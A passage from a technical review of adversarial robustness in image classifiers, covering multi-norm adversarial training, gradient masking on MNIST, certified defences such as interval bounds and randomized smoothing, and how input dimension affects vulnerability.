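| All three, worst example | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

If robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the others, a single network could reach 71.8% in the last column, the lowest of the three specialists' scores. The best combined network on MNIST fell 19.4 points short. The gap was only 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, where the best network reached 61.1% out of a possible 66.2% with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. By this measure, MNIST was harder than CIFAR-10 despite its simpler images.

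Training against each kind of change separately can also leave a network vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained another MNIST network against both L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change per image, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

### How PGD training can mask gradients

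The thresholds also explain why gradient attacks once made the MNIST network look robust in the L2 norm. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, their L∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD with a budget of 2. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, cut this to 14.0%.

Most of a digit's pixels are black background, where the threshold filters are off and their gradient is zero. An L2 attacker could switch the filters on by raising a few of these pixels past 0.3, but can't tell from the gradient which ones to raise. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel past the threshold, so the zero gradient there doesn't hinder this attacker. But a dark grey pixel at 0.1 can still rise to 0.4, which may be why Square Attack slightly outperformed AutoAttack's gradient-based parts on the MNIST network even in the L∞ norm.

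Tramèr and Boneh's L2-trained network was far more robust to L2 changes than the L∞-trained one, yet it scored lower under L2 PGD, 74.7% against 78.1%. As with FGSM training, a network that masks its gradients can do better on the training objective than one that is actually robust. The L2 training happened to reach a solution that did worse on its own objective but held up much better against other attacks.

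Training on all three norms worked less well because the networks learned thresholds to resist L∞ changes, and these thresholds masked their gradients in the other two norms. Researchers had thought that training on a strong many-step attack would prevent such masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the training, which would take a lot of computation.

Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found a cheaper improvement in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Instead of running a separate attack for each norm, they run one attack that considers all the norms at every step:

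1. From the current altered image, take one L∞ step, one L2 step and one L1 step, each as a separate candidate.
2. Project each candidate back into the budget for its own norm.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and repeat from there.

On MNIST, with the same three budgets, this training gave 58.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose the norm, while the best of the earlier combinations reached 42.1% in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, this training reached 47.0% and the best earlier combination 40.6%. The new MNIST network had fewer threshold filters, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's explanation. Training was also less sensitive to its settings. About 40% of the MNIST runs exceeded 50% accuracy against a smaller set of attacks, while only a tenth of the runs that trained on the worst example exceeded 40% accuracy.

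Maini and colleagues also report 65.2% for their network on MNIST, against the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh published. That comparison is too generous because they ran their attacks without restarts, believing that the earlier tests had none, while Tramèr and Boneh report 40 restarts for their gradient attacks on MNIST. The 58.4% comes from a stronger test and is still above 52.4%, so the improvement is real but probably smaller than 13 points. Robustness in several norms also still comes with lower accuracy under L∞ attacks, where the new network scored 62.7% and a network trained on L∞ alone scored 90.3%.

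### When the digit itself changes

All these tests assume that no change within the budget alters an image's correct label. If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, a network that still classifies the image as a 3 counts as robust although it is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such images invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

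To make altered images automatically, the researchers searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. They made 100 images this way for each norm and budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

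| Images | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L∞ budget 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The customary budget of 0.3 is too large for at least a fifth of MNIST digits. People can usually read a digit through random noise of that size, but a deliberate change does more damage. An attacker can fade the real strokes to 0.7 and draw false ones at 0.3. At a budget of 0.4, the real strokes can be faded to 0.6 and the false ones drawn at 0.4, which makes them hard to tell apart by eye. A network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 still recovers the original digit perfectly if that digit was purely black and white.

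The researchers then compared several networks' labels with people's on the relabelled images. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched people's labels on 33% of these images, and the PGD-trained network on none. The sets of images were small, but across a series of networks trained at different budgets, matches also became less frequent as the training budget grew. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

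A correct proof of robustness doesn't help if the budget is too large, because it then guarantees the original label on images that people read differently. One defence had a proof that it would keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, they matched people's labels 12% of the time.

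Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the dataset has hardly any of the in-between shapes that an overly stable network would misclassify. The researchers give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5. This count shouldn't help much in telling whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, and changes of up to 0.4 in pixel brightness barely affect it. Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network did.

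At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The best guess for that square is 1, the most common digit in the MNIST test set (1,135 of 10,000 images), so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 11.35%.

Sharma and Chen got exactly this figure when they retrained the network of Mądry and colleagues at larger budgets. At 0.5 and nearly every budget above it, the network scored 11.35% on both altered and unaltered digits, presumably because it always predicted "1". Training failed in the same way at 0.4, but that budget is too small to turn a digit into the grey square, and other researchers have trained networks successfully with it, so the failure had some other cause.

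### What MNIST can still show

The MNIST network does what it was trained to do, as Tramèr and Boneh point out in its defence. It shows that PGD training can find a robust solution when one exists, even one that the researchers hadn't designed and couldn't reproduce by hand. But we can't infer much from it about whether such a solution exists for other images. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues suggested that MNIST images being easy to round might explain why robustness had been so much harder to achieve on ImageNet, where they knew of no comparably simple way to clean up an image. The CIFAR-10 network is therefore a better guide to what PGD training does for photographs.

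MNIST is not solved either. Maini and colleagues report the best score here against all three norms at once, and it is only 58.4%, so new defences can still fail on this simple dataset. A better test would also need budgets that people have checked, since a defence can raise its score at a budget of 0.3 by ignoring changes that a person would notice.

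## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

Researchers can prove that a network is robust around a given image, but usually only if they trained or modified the network to make the proof possible. Doing so reduces accuracy slightly on MNIST and a lot on CIFAR-10. On full-size photographs, the proofs cover only very small changes to the image.

### The gap between attack and proof

An attack can miss adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that survived 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts, at a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change within that budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

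A proof can also fail when no adversarial example exists. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used PGD to train small networks that kept 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack on MNIST at 0.3 and 41.99% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They then ran a leading verification program on ten images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it proved none of them robust. They list the certified accuracy of both networks as roughly zero. The MNIST network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 0% to 93.83%, though the attack results make a value near 93.83% much more likely.

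### Exact verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

1. Let each pixel value vary within the budget, and between 0 and 1.
2. Write each linear layer of the network as a set of equations.
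3. Write each ReLU unit as a set of inequalities with an on/off switch.
4. Require some wrong label to score higher than the correct one.
5. Ask a solver for values that satisfy all of this at once.

Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that there is no solution, it has proved the network robust for that image.

For step 3, take a unit that reads two pixels, with values 0.5 and 0.4, and outputs h = ReLU(z), where z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. On the unaltered image z is 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, the first pixel can move z by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.3, so z lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and h between 0 and 0.8. The solver gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

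h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ 0.8a,  h ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. A unit whose z keeps the same sign over the whole budget needs no switch, because it is either always off or always linear.

The solving time depends more on the number of switches than on the size of the network. In the worst case, the solver has to try all 2ⁿ combinations of n switches. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLU units, at a budget of 0.1. The network trained to be easy to verify needed 121 switches and 3.5 seconds for an average digit. The PGD-trained network needed 546 switches and 136 seconds, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 3% of the digits.

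For some networks, the solver either proved robustness or found an adversarial example for every one of the 10,000 test digits, which gives the exact number of errors PGD missed. The networks in this table share one design and were trained for verification at the budget shown.

| Budget | Error rate under PGD | Exact error rate | Digits PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 |
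| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 |

PGD comes close to the worst case at small perturbation budgets but falls well short at 0.4. On a PGD-trained network with 400 units and a budget of 0.1, PGD attacks produced an error rate of 9.03%, while the true worst-case rate was 9.74%. This directly supports Mądry and colleagues' view that PGD is a good stand-in for the worst case, but only on a tiny network and at a third of their budget.

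The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLU units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the photographs. But the network classified only 27% of unaltered photographs correctly, so its accuracy under attack could be no higher than that.

### Training with interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues used a much cheaper method, interval bound propagation, which extends the range calculation in the example above to the whole network. For each layer, the program keeps the midpoint μ and half-width r of every unit's range. A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes them to

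μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the weights without their signs. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of the range separately. In the example, the midpoint is 0.3 and the half-width is (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5, which gives −0.2 to 0.8 before the ReLU and 0 to 0.8 after it. If the correct label's lowest possible score in the last layer is above every other label's highest, no permitted change can alter the answer. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

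These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be far too wide because the method ignores how the units' values are related. If a later unit subtracts h from an exact copy of h, the true result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives −0.8 to 0.8.

Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to have narrow ranges. They built a set of worst-case scores, with the correct label at its lowest and all the others at their highest, and minimised

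κ · (loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

The weight κ falls from 1 to 1/2 while the budget grows slowly from zero, because training is unstable otherwise. The second term here is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD training minimises a lower bound on it.

The networks adapted so well that on MNIST at 0.3, the interval calculation alone proved 91.79% of digits robust, and an exact solver raised this only to 91.95%. Training a small network took 3.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 32.04%, but clean accuracy was only 49.5%.

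Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds has consistently done worse than training with looser ones. They cite an explanation that tighter bounds make the objective less smooth and harder to optimise. The leading methods instead mix the interval loss with a PGD loss. In their own version, AD-CERT, a PGD-trained teacher network first assigns probabilities to the unaltered image. A student network learns to give the same probabilities on a PGD-altered copy, while the interval loss keeps the student's ranges narrow.

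On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, a gap of less than one percentage point. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, of which the student classified 53.69% correctly and its teacher 73.55%.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid following the computation through the layers, so their method works for a network of any size or design. They wrap the network in a vote:

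1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change if the image moves by an L2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

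Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2. With σ = 0.5 and those two probabilities, R is about 0.25 × 4 = 1.

The formula holds because changing the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning label can't lose many votes. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and the winning label keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 is two standard deviations, which lowers the winning label's share from 97.7% to 50% in the worst case.

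Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A, accepting a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies that label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, although training the network on noisy images helps. The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs, with the best σ for each radius.

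| L2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. If the correct label leads by a margin m, and the margin can change by at most K per unit of distance, then no change to the image smaller than m/K can alter the predicted label. The limit K is called a Lipschitz constant, and once it is known, certifying an image takes one forward pass, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. A good value for K is hard to find because the limits for successive layers multiply. If each of ten layers has a limit that is 10% too high, the product is 2.6 times too high. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built most of their network from operations that preserve distances exactly, and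 scaled it to two billion parameters.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically searched the settings of old and new interval training methods. The table compares their best MNIST result and other leading certified results with the accuracy that networks have kept under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
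|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 94.00% (interval training, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues) | 96.27% (PGD-trained network of Gowal and colleagues, under PGD) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 40.39% (SortNet) | Over 65% (several networks on RobustBench, under AutoAttack) |
| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 41.2% (LipNeXt) | |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | 22.4% (LipNeXt) | |

The ImageNet rows have no attack figure because attacks on ImageNet are usually measured in the L∞ norm. LipNeXt has the best ImageNet results among Lipschitz networks, but not the overall record at radius 1, where smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019. Unlike smoothing's certificates, LipNeXt's have no chance of error. SortNet is also a Lipschitz network, and its special design suits this CIFAR-10 budget particularly well. The best figure for ordinary ReLU networks is AD-CERT's 35.84%.

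Progress at the larger budgets has nearly stopped. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35% with plain interval training, the 2018 method, just by choosing better settings, so the newer methods have added about half a point. They have added more at the smaller budget of 2/255, where AD-CERT reaches 65.08% and tuned interval training reaches 55.99%. On MNIST, the best methods are so close that Kaulen and colleagues suspect a ceiling.

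Even these figures somewhat overstate the results to expect on new images, although each proof is valid for its own image. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they used separate CIFAR-10 images to choose settings, the results were almost always worse.

### Why proofs weaken as inputs grow

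Larger photographs call for larger networks, which usually means more switches for an exact solver. Verification is already slow on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 and 1,585 hours verifying the networks from two training methods at 2/255. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing how the two methods compared. Much of the original time had therefore gone on images the solver could not settle anyway.

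Interval bounds remain quick to compute, but their errors build up with every layer. Gowal and colleagues tried them on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Their network classified 16% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and they could certify 6.13%. A PGD-trained network classified 48% correctly without an attack and 30% under PGD.

Smoothing works on large networks, but its guarantee is in the L2 norm. For inputs of dimension d, a certificate with L2 radius R covers L∞ changes only up to R/√d. The table converts an L2 radius of 1 to the corresponding L∞ radius.

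| Dataset | Input dimension | L∞ radius | Customary L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 (4.6/255) | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0026 (0.66/255) | 4/255 |

On ImageNet, the radius of 1 is too small to cover a change of even one grey level in every pixel value. Covering the usual budget would require a radius of 6.1, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images at half that radius.

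Cohen and colleagues show that a cleverer proof could not extend the guarantee beyond R, because for any larger change, some network with the same p_A and p_B would change its vote. A better L∞ guarantee therefore needs a different kind of noise or more information about the network. In 2020, Yang, Blum, Kumar and their respective colleagues examined how smoothing's L∞ radius shrinks with input dimension, which Kumar's group called a "curse of dimensionality". According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Yang and colleagues got state-of-the-art L∞ certificates simply by converting L2 ones from Gaussian noise.

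The table overstates the problem by holding the L2 radius fixed. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution version of the same image can tolerate more noise. Going from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 replaces each pixel with a block of 16, and averaging over a block cuts the noise to a quarter. The network could then tolerate four times the σ, which would make R four times larger. Since √d is also four times larger, the L∞ radius would stay the same, but it is already small on small images.

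### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one image, one norm and one budget. A proof for L∞ changes of up to 0.3 does not cover an attacker who turns four pixels from black to white or rotates the digit. The proof also guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same under the changes it covers. That answer may still be wrong, and a new photograph comes with no correct label to check it against.

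Smoothing has another gap in practice, because the program declines to answer when the vote is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can cause this with a change slightly smaller than R. The certificate rules out a different answer from the ideal vote, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will answer.

The right answer can also change within the budget. For one MNIST defence, people mostly rejected the proven answers on digits altered by hand. Tjeng and colleagues' method can handle other sets of changes that linear inequalities can describe, but they leave open how to define a set that produces only images people would see as the same.

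## Does a larger input make a classifier easier to fool?

In practice, trained networks are usually easier to fool on larger images, in that a smaller change per pixel is enough. This isn't inevitable, because a classifier can always shrink a large image before labelling it. The theorems that seem to show adversarial examples are unavoidable rely on an assumption that real photographs probably don't meet.

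### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest reason to expect trouble with large inputs. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. As with a linear loss, an attacker who may change every value by ε can move the score by up to

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The limit on each value is the same for a small image and a large one, but the sum for the large image has more terms. The table shows how far the score moves at a budget of 8/255, under three assumptions about the weights.

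| Input dimension | Average weight of 0.01 | Equal weights, total L2 length 1 | Equal weights that add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 1.7 | 0.031 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 47 | 12 | 0.031 |

If the average size of the weights stays fixed, the attack moves the score 192 times as far on an ImageNet photograph as on an MNIST digit. If the weights shrink so that their L2 norm stays at 1, the factor is about 14, the square root of 192. If they shrink faster still, so that the score is the average pixel value, the size of the image makes no difference. We therefore can't tell from the linear argument whether larger inputs make a classifier easier to fool without knowing how the weights shrink as the input grows.

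Random noise does far less damage than an attack because its effects mostly cancel. If each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, a score whose weight vector has length 1 typically moves by about 0.03, whatever the input size. For an ImageNet-sized input, the attack moves the score 388 times as far.

Even MNIST digits have enough pixels for this to matter. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after FGSM changed each pixel by 0.25.

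For neural networks, the middle assumption is the most realistic, at least before training. Training usually starts from random weights whose typical size is one over the square root of the number of inputs to a unit. Much larger weights would make the signals grow from layer to layer, and much smaller ones would make them fade. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the linear growth that Goodfellow and colleagues predicted with growth in √d. They proved this for untrained ReLU networks of almost any layout, including convolutional ones.

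*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses a different argument to prove that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width have adversarial examples, so the weakness exists before training begins.

Training can remove some of the vulnerability that comes with a larger input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues does roughly this with threshold filters. Trained networks are also not close to linear over large changes to the input, which is why PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM. The linear approximation works better for small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it predicted vulnerability well at a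 budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

### Shrinking a large image back to a small one

A higher input dimension alone cannot destroy robustness. Suppose someone enlarges an MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of 16 identical ones, which raises the input dimension from 784 to 12,544. A classifier can undo the enlargement by averaging each block. If an attacker changes no pixel by more than ε, no block's average changes by more than ε either. The classifier can then pass the averaged image to a network trained on ordinary digits, which faces the same L∞ budget as before. Any robust accuracy possible on the small digits is therefore possible on the large ones.

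Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved the equivalent result for the L2 norm. When each side of the image is made b times longer, the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier becomes exactly b times larger, and so does the L2 length of the image.

Ordinary training doesn't find this solution, because nothing in the training data requires it. Suppose a block contains four copies of a pixel with value x. A linear classifier with weights 0.4, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2 adds 0.4x to its score, and so does one with four weights of 0.1. The two agree on every enlarged image, but an attacker can move the first one's score by 1.2ε and the second one's by only 0.4ε. This is because the first classifier responds to differences between the copies, which an attacker can create even though they never occur in the data.

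Experiments fit this account. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 pixels, networks trained in the ordinary way became much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool the network roughly doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-10, copying pixels to enlarge the photographs to up to 256 × 256 and using networks with the same number of weights at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on the size, but vulnerability after ordinary training grew with √d. Stronger PGD training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, as if the network had learned to shrink the photographs first. However, the attack changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about one fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the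 experiment does not show that PGD training removes the effect of size at the budgets researchers normally use.

They also tried building averaging into the network. Many networks shrink the image from layer to layer by skipping positions, which offers no protection. Replacing the skipping with averages over small blocks made CIFAR-10 networks more robust at almost the same clean accuracy, though the gain in robustness was smaller than their theory predicted.

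A classifier can also average blocks of pixels in a real high-resolution photograph. Averaging loses detail, but it cannot increase the L∞ size of an adversarial change. The best possible classifier for large photographs is therefore at least as robust as the best one for shrunken copies, and it may be better because it can also use the detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found signs of this on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into 12 broad classes. PGD training gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness at 256 × 256 than on smaller versions of the same photographs.

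An image's content can matter more than its number of values. An MNIST digit enlarged to 56 × 56 has 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both datasets have ten classes. Shafahi and colleagues found networks trained on CIFAR-10 far more vulnerable than those trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. The difference between Mądry and colleagues' results on the two datasets is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the fourfold difference in input dimension.

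### What high-dimensional geometry guarantees

Several papers from 2018 concluded that adversarial examples are unavoidable for whole families of problems when the input is large. The papers rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set that fills a reasonable share of the space.

Images of pure noise give a simple example. Each value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and a classifier calls an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5. The more values an image has, the closer its average tends to be to 0.5. With 784 values, 99.7% of the images have an average within 0.031 of 0.5, so an attacker can change almost any label by shifting every value by about 8/255. With 150,528 values, a shift of 0.0022, just over half a grey level, is enough.

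Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task in which the two classes are concentric spheres, and found that even a very small error rate puts an error close to almost every point. Saeed Mahloujifar, Dimitrios Diochnos and Mohammad Mahmoody extended the argument to every imperfect classifier, provided the data is concentrated enough. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes the idea as taking the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong and expanding it by the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), also by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, works this out for uniformly distributed inputs.

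Suppose a classifier's errors fill 1% of the cube of all possible images. Shafahi and colleagues prove an inequality which implies that at least 99% of the cube then lies within an L2 distance of 1.86 of an error. This distance is the same however many values an image has, while the typical distance between two random images grows from about 11 for images with 784 values to about 158 for images with 150,528 values.

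A perfect classifier would escape this argument because it has no errors to reach. Shafahi and colleagues closed that gap with a bound that applies to every classifier. Choose a label that the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. The classifier either gets the image wrong already or can be made to by an L2 change of at most ε, with a probability of at least

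1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest value of the class's probability density, which measures how tightly its images are clustered. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over half of it has U = 2. The table applies the bound to an attacker whose mean squared change is 0.0001, equivalent to changing every value by 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels.

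| Input dimension | L2 budget | Wrong or vulnerable, U = 1 | Wrong or vulnerable, U = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.28 | at least 56% | at least 11% |
| 3,072 | 0.55 | at least 89% | at least 78% |
| 150,528 | 3.9 | almost all | almost all |

The 56% is less alarming than it looks because, if a class covers the whole cube and the classifier gives its label to at most half of it, the classifier gets at least half of the class wrong before any attack. The case U = 2 is more informative, since two classes can then fill separate halves of the cube and a perfect classifier can exist. The difference between the two cases shrinks as the input grows, and at ImageNet dimensions the bound leaves almost no points safe in either.

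The bound gives no guarantee at the L∞ budgets used in most adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues show that this limit comes from the geometry of the cube, not just from a weak proof. A classifier that only compares one pixel with 0.5 shows why. On noise images, an L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the label only if that pixel is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of images at any input size. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change every label by using the whole budget on that pixel.

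### Why real photographs can escape the bound

Unlike in noise, neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar values, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube and U can be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the data matters more than the dimension.

In a simple example, the bound fails completely. Every pixel of a "dark" image lies between 0 and 0.1, and every pixel of a "light" image lies between 0.9 and 1. With 784 pixels, each class fills a share of 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, so U is at least 10⁷⁸⁴ and the bound is far below zero. Yet a classifier that compares the average pixel value with 0.5 withstands every L∞ change smaller than 0.4, however many pixels the images have.

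In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) turned this observation into two theorems. They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Later researchers call such a class "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which causes the problem.

The first theorem states that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. An image is safe from an attack only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, so the safe images must fit into what is left of that region after trimming a layer of thickness ε from its edge. In high dimensions, trimming even a thin layer off a shape removes almost all its volume. If a ball loses 1% of its radius, 0.04% of its volume remains in 784 dimensions, and about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of it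 remains in 150,528.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes can occupy the same small region, where even an accurate classifier may be impossible. The second theorem shows that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localised in regions that are also far enough apart. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images are probably localised, since people recognise them robustly and some networks have robustness certificates on them. But their proof doesn't provide a general way to find the robust classifier, so training may still fail to find it.

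### The same photographs at four resolutions

Most comparisons of input size either enlarge small images artificially or compare different datasets. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, instead shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks at each size. They used three datasets:

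- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They first checked for localisation by fitting a box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and only 0.05 at 96 × 96. The box's volume is the product of thousands of these lengths, so it is close to zero, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes vacuous.

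However, the boxes may be too small. The calculation needs more images than there are input values, so the researchers made 36 to 100 altered copies of each original. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a fair sample of the class. They also did not test whether the classes are far enough apart, a test they consider generally infeasible for real images. The classes therefore seem to meet the necessary condition for robustness, but nobody knows whether they meet the sufficient one.

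The main experiment covered 192 networks, with four designs and four kinds of training or defence at each resolution of each dataset. For every network, the researchers measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the result for the most robust network at each resolution, first as a typical change per value (the root mean square, in grey levels out of 255) and then as a total L2 distance.

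| Dataset | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Grey levels per value | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed | Total L2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Grey levels per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30 | Total L2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Grey levels per value | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| ResynthDB | Total L2 distance | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

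On all three datasets, the change per value fell with each increase in image size, but the total L2 distance was higher at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on how one measures the change. The change per value is the better guide to whether a person would notice the attack, and by that measure larger images are easier to attack.

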